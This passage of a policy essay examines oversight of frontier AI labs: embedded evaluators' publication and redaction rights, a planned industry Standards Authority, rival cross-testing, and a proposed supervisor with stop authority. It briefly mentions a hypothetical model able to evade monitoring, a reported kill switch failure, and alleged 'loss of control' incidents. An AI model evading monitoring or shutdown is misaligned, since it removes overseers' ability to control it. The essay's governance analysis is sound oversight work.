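Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed on September 29, without mentioning what Altman had promised on September 12. He hopes the pilot will lead to the stronger commitment.

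### Who may publish, who chooses and who pays

The evaluators had to negotiate for the right to publish. Amodei had written that they should be able to report their main findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, another Reuters story, reports that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared losing trade secrets. By October 8 Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

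Anthropic is now developing three tiers of access. An evaluator in the lowest tier does a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact parts. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and similar rights to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, and METR can question these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

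OpenAI also redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. These modest rights prevent a company from presenting a heavily edited report as complete. If METR thinks a release is dangerous and Anthropic disagrees, METR can tell the public, but the reported terms do not let it delay the release.

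Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators. Neither side in Korea had that much influence, since its enemy nominated half of the inspectors. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. This is a good standard, but it is hard to meet when evaluators have so few potential customers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work. Accenture, a consulting company, will evaluate Anthropic's models, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. A firm with that much invested would have a lot to lose if AI companies stopped letting it evaluate their models.

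According to The Indian Express, the companies have considered barring evaluators inside one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets between competitors, but it would make a jointly run model harder to oversee. If developers A and B share a model, each company may hold only half of the evidence about a joint decision. An observer at A might see A's engineers ask for more testing and never learn why B refused. If each partner can also redact the final report, the public will read only what both allow. A and B would do better to admit one team to both companies, with one set of rules on redaction.

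METR's access at Anthropic was the most extensive of these arrangements as of early December. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report in Anthropic's lowest tier, and talks with others, including Hugging Face, were at an early stage. Anthropic has promised a policy on embedded evaluators but does not appear to have published one. Until it does, outsiders have to piece the rules together from announcements and news reports, and cannot easily tell which of METR's rights the next evaluator would get.

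### The planned Standards Authority

Each embedded team works under one company's rules. In a related complaint, OpenAI says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the companies were working together. The idea came from a proposal Demis Hassabis made in July. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the testers would need scarce experts and a lot of computing power. Nine days after that confirmation, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were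 going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a longer summary of The Information's report, that the White House told the companies to agree among themselves first. The Authority would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their existing safety commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

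The planners modeled the Authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The Authority would have no such overseer, and Stan reports that the companies have not set out its enforcement powers. Without those powers, it could describe good conduct and embarrass a member that fell short, but it could do little more if embarrassment did not change the member's behavior.

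Its independence is also doubtful, since the companies it judges would help create it and probably pay for it. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Both have a point, because a rule that costs OpenAI little could ruin a small competitor. According to 李, however, Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first round of assessments, so the initial burden would fall mainly on the founders.

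The observers may have conflicts of interest too. The possible scientific advisers in that account include Beth Barnes, who founded METR. If she took the job, she would be advising a body that certifies auditors while METR worked as an auditor. Some of the people on the list had not heard from the planners, so the conflict may never arise.

It is unclear whether the Authority had launched by early December. The detailed accounts all date from September, when it had a provisional name and a list of candidates but no confirmed chief executive, membership rules or powers. Even if it has launched since, two partners could not yet rely on it to settle a dispute about a shared model.

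### Rivals as testers

OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models once, in the summer of 2025, and each published its findings. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that by September 2026 they were negotiating a legally binding pact for such testing. Each would look for weaknesses and unexpected behaviour in the other's commercial models through an API, the channel that ordinary software developers use. Neither would keep the other's data. There is no public indication that they have signed the pact.

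A rival company has the expertise to be a good tester, does not depend on the other company for income, and has a strong motive to find faults. It might also exaggerate them, so readers would want enough evidence to judge for themselves. The promise not to keep data could make that harder unless the pact lets the tester keep proof of the faults it finds.

The bigger limit is that a tester with API access can see what a model does but not who approved it or what they knew. The pact also covers models already on sale, so a serious fault might reach customers before the rival found it. Elon Musk has proposed that laboratories test one another's models before release, which would be more useful.

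If developers A and B share a model, they could not rely on testing each other's work, because each would be testing its own. They would need a third developer, with access before release and permission to publish. That developer would learn a lot about a competitor's next product, and A and B would have to decide whether to accept that.

### An observer on OpenAI's board

Another observer at OpenAI is the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation that controls the business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the chair would sit on the Foundation's board but not the business's board. The chair, then Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would instead have the right to attend the business board's meetings and receive its information on safety.

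Kolter is an observer at those meetings because he cannot vote. But his committee can halt the release of a model, so in that role he is closer to a supervisor. The combination is unusually useful because he can hear the commercial reasons for a launch and then help decide whether it is safe.

It also has weaknesses. Almost all of the other directors served on both boards when the agreement took effect, so the committee answers to people who also run the business. The public learns little from its work. In an interview soon after the restructuring, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He can inform only the directors. METR can inform the public, but it has no power to stop anything.

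These rights were apparently still in force in December 2026. They did not satisfy Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November. ITPro quotes his claim that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. If it is true, people will reasonably ask what the committee knew about the other 79 incidents.

If A and B form a joint company, they could copy the idea by giving the chair of an independent safety committee a non-voting seat at every meeting of the joint board. If they have only a contract, the chair would also need to attend the meetings where each partner privately decides what to ask of the other.

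### Decision records and a supervisor

Besides access, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask first for a named person responsible for every important decision about a frontier model, and for a record written before anyone acts on the decision. The record should show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. The outcome is added later.

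The record's timing matters most. Suppose an engineer at B warns on Tuesday that a new version can evade monitoring. A's release manager overrides the warning on Wednesday and releases the model on Thursday. If the manager records the warning and the reason for overriding it on Wednesday, an outsider can later see whether the warning could have changed the decision. A manager who writes the record after an accident may play down the warning or leave it out.

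A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary naming the owner. The supervisor would keep objectors' names confidential so that junior employees could speak up without being punished. A later review would judge the decision rather than its result. If it judged results, managers would choose whatever was easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients.

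Under a two-key rule, two people decide, so the record would need both names. This would reduce the problem of many hands but not remove it, since hundreds of earlier choices may have made a release almost inevitable. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want records of those choices too, such as which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. That could create a lot of paperwork, and A and B would have to decide how much to record.

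The supervisor would be a team inside each laboratory. It would differ from today's embedded evaluators in who controls its income and what it can do.

| | METR at Anthropic | The proposed supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the team | Presumably Anthropic | Not the laboratory |
| Money | No settled system for the industry | A fund that all participating laboratories pay into |
| Strongest power | Publishing its findings and disputing redactions | Stopping certain actions |
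| If management disagrees | METR can make the disagreement public | The dispute goes to a named manager, the board and then an independent body, with time limits |

The stop authority would cover a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of ability, or letting AI agents operate outside a test environment. The person who holds this authority would not report to the laboratory's chief executive.

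Pooled funding is probably the best idea here, because a laboratory could no longer punish an unwelcome finding by cancelling the evaluator's contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that nobody should provide more than 20% of the budget for the independent body at the top, which requires at least five contributors. Two developers could not meet that limit alone, so they would need money from other laboratories or from the investors whom the proposal also expects to contribute.

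A supervisor with the legal authority to stop a model also needs a shutdown mechanism that works. Fladgate reports that on September 20 an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the answer. To support their case, the authors cite 50 older institutions, from football referees to bank supervisors, which they describe as illustrations rather than proof. Some of these institutions failed. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had strong powers over it, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

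They don't expect a laboratory to accept all this at once. A company could publish its decision owners immediately, without anyone's agreement. The stop authority would come later, through a contract that takes effect only when enough laboratories have signed, so that the first to sign isn't held back alone. Legislation would follow the contract.

### Does a veto make another commander?

One objection is that a supervisor that can block a release is no longer independent of it. A joint model already strains Fayol's rule of unity of command, and a third party with a veto could make this worse, especially by attaching conditions to its consent. If the supervisor repeatedly refuses releases until the developers retrain the model in a particular way, it is helping to design the model and may then be reluctant to find fault with the result.

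Rosenbacke and colleagues do not answer this objection at length, but they mention the tribunes of ancient Rome, who had the power to stop officials but not to run anything. That distinction is helpful, but the tribunes are a poor example of it, because in 133 BC two of them used their power to stop things in a fight over how to run Rome. One vetoed a land reform that the other, Tiberius Gracchus, had proposed. Gracchus responded by forbidding public business until the people could vote on the reform, and then had his colleague removed from office.

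A better reply is that the proposal limits the supervisor. It could act only on the published list, it would need a specified kind of evidence, and the laboratory would have the right to a fast appeal. The supervisor would have to record its reasons for acting or not acting, and it would give no orders between those decisions. Engineers would not face contradictory commands, as long as everyone agrees that a valid order to stop outranks an order to go ahead. This fits the narrower version of Fayol's rule, in which each matter has one final authority.

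The three examples on the list also mostly concern permission to start something, where an extra veto does the least harm. An emergency stop for a model already in use would need separate rules.

Conditions remain the hardest part. The contract could require the supervisor to name the danger it wants removed and leave the method to the developers. For example, the supervisor might say that the model must not help users build a particular weapon, but not tell A which training data to use. This separation can be hard to keep in practice, since there may be only one known way to remove the danger. A supervisor with a veto will therefore have some influence over the model's design, and it has to answer for that. This seems acceptable if the alternative is an expert who sees a disaster coming and can only write about it.

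A supervisor could also keep A or B from using a stop as commercial leverage. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend. In a version for two partners, either could stop the model for 48 hours, after which it would restart unless the supervisor extended the stop.

Suppose the supervisor has the same invented error rates as the parties in the Bosnian example, 5% for false alarms and 10% for missed stops. If it had its own stop button, needless stops would rise from 9.75% of occasions to 14.3%. If it could only extend stops that a partner had begun, needless stops of more than 48 hours would happen on 0.5% of occasions (9.75% × 5%). But it would also let a tenth of the justified stops lapse, so the partners might want a second opinion before a restart.

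The supervisor can lose the powers the contract grants, as the Korean inspectors lost theirs. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract binds a laboratory least when stopping would harm it most, because the laboratory can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Two partners could make the supervisor harder to remove by agreeing that neither can end its access without the other's consent, which is more protection than the inspectors had in 1956. But if both partners want to release the model, they can dismiss the supervisor together, and only a law could prevent that.
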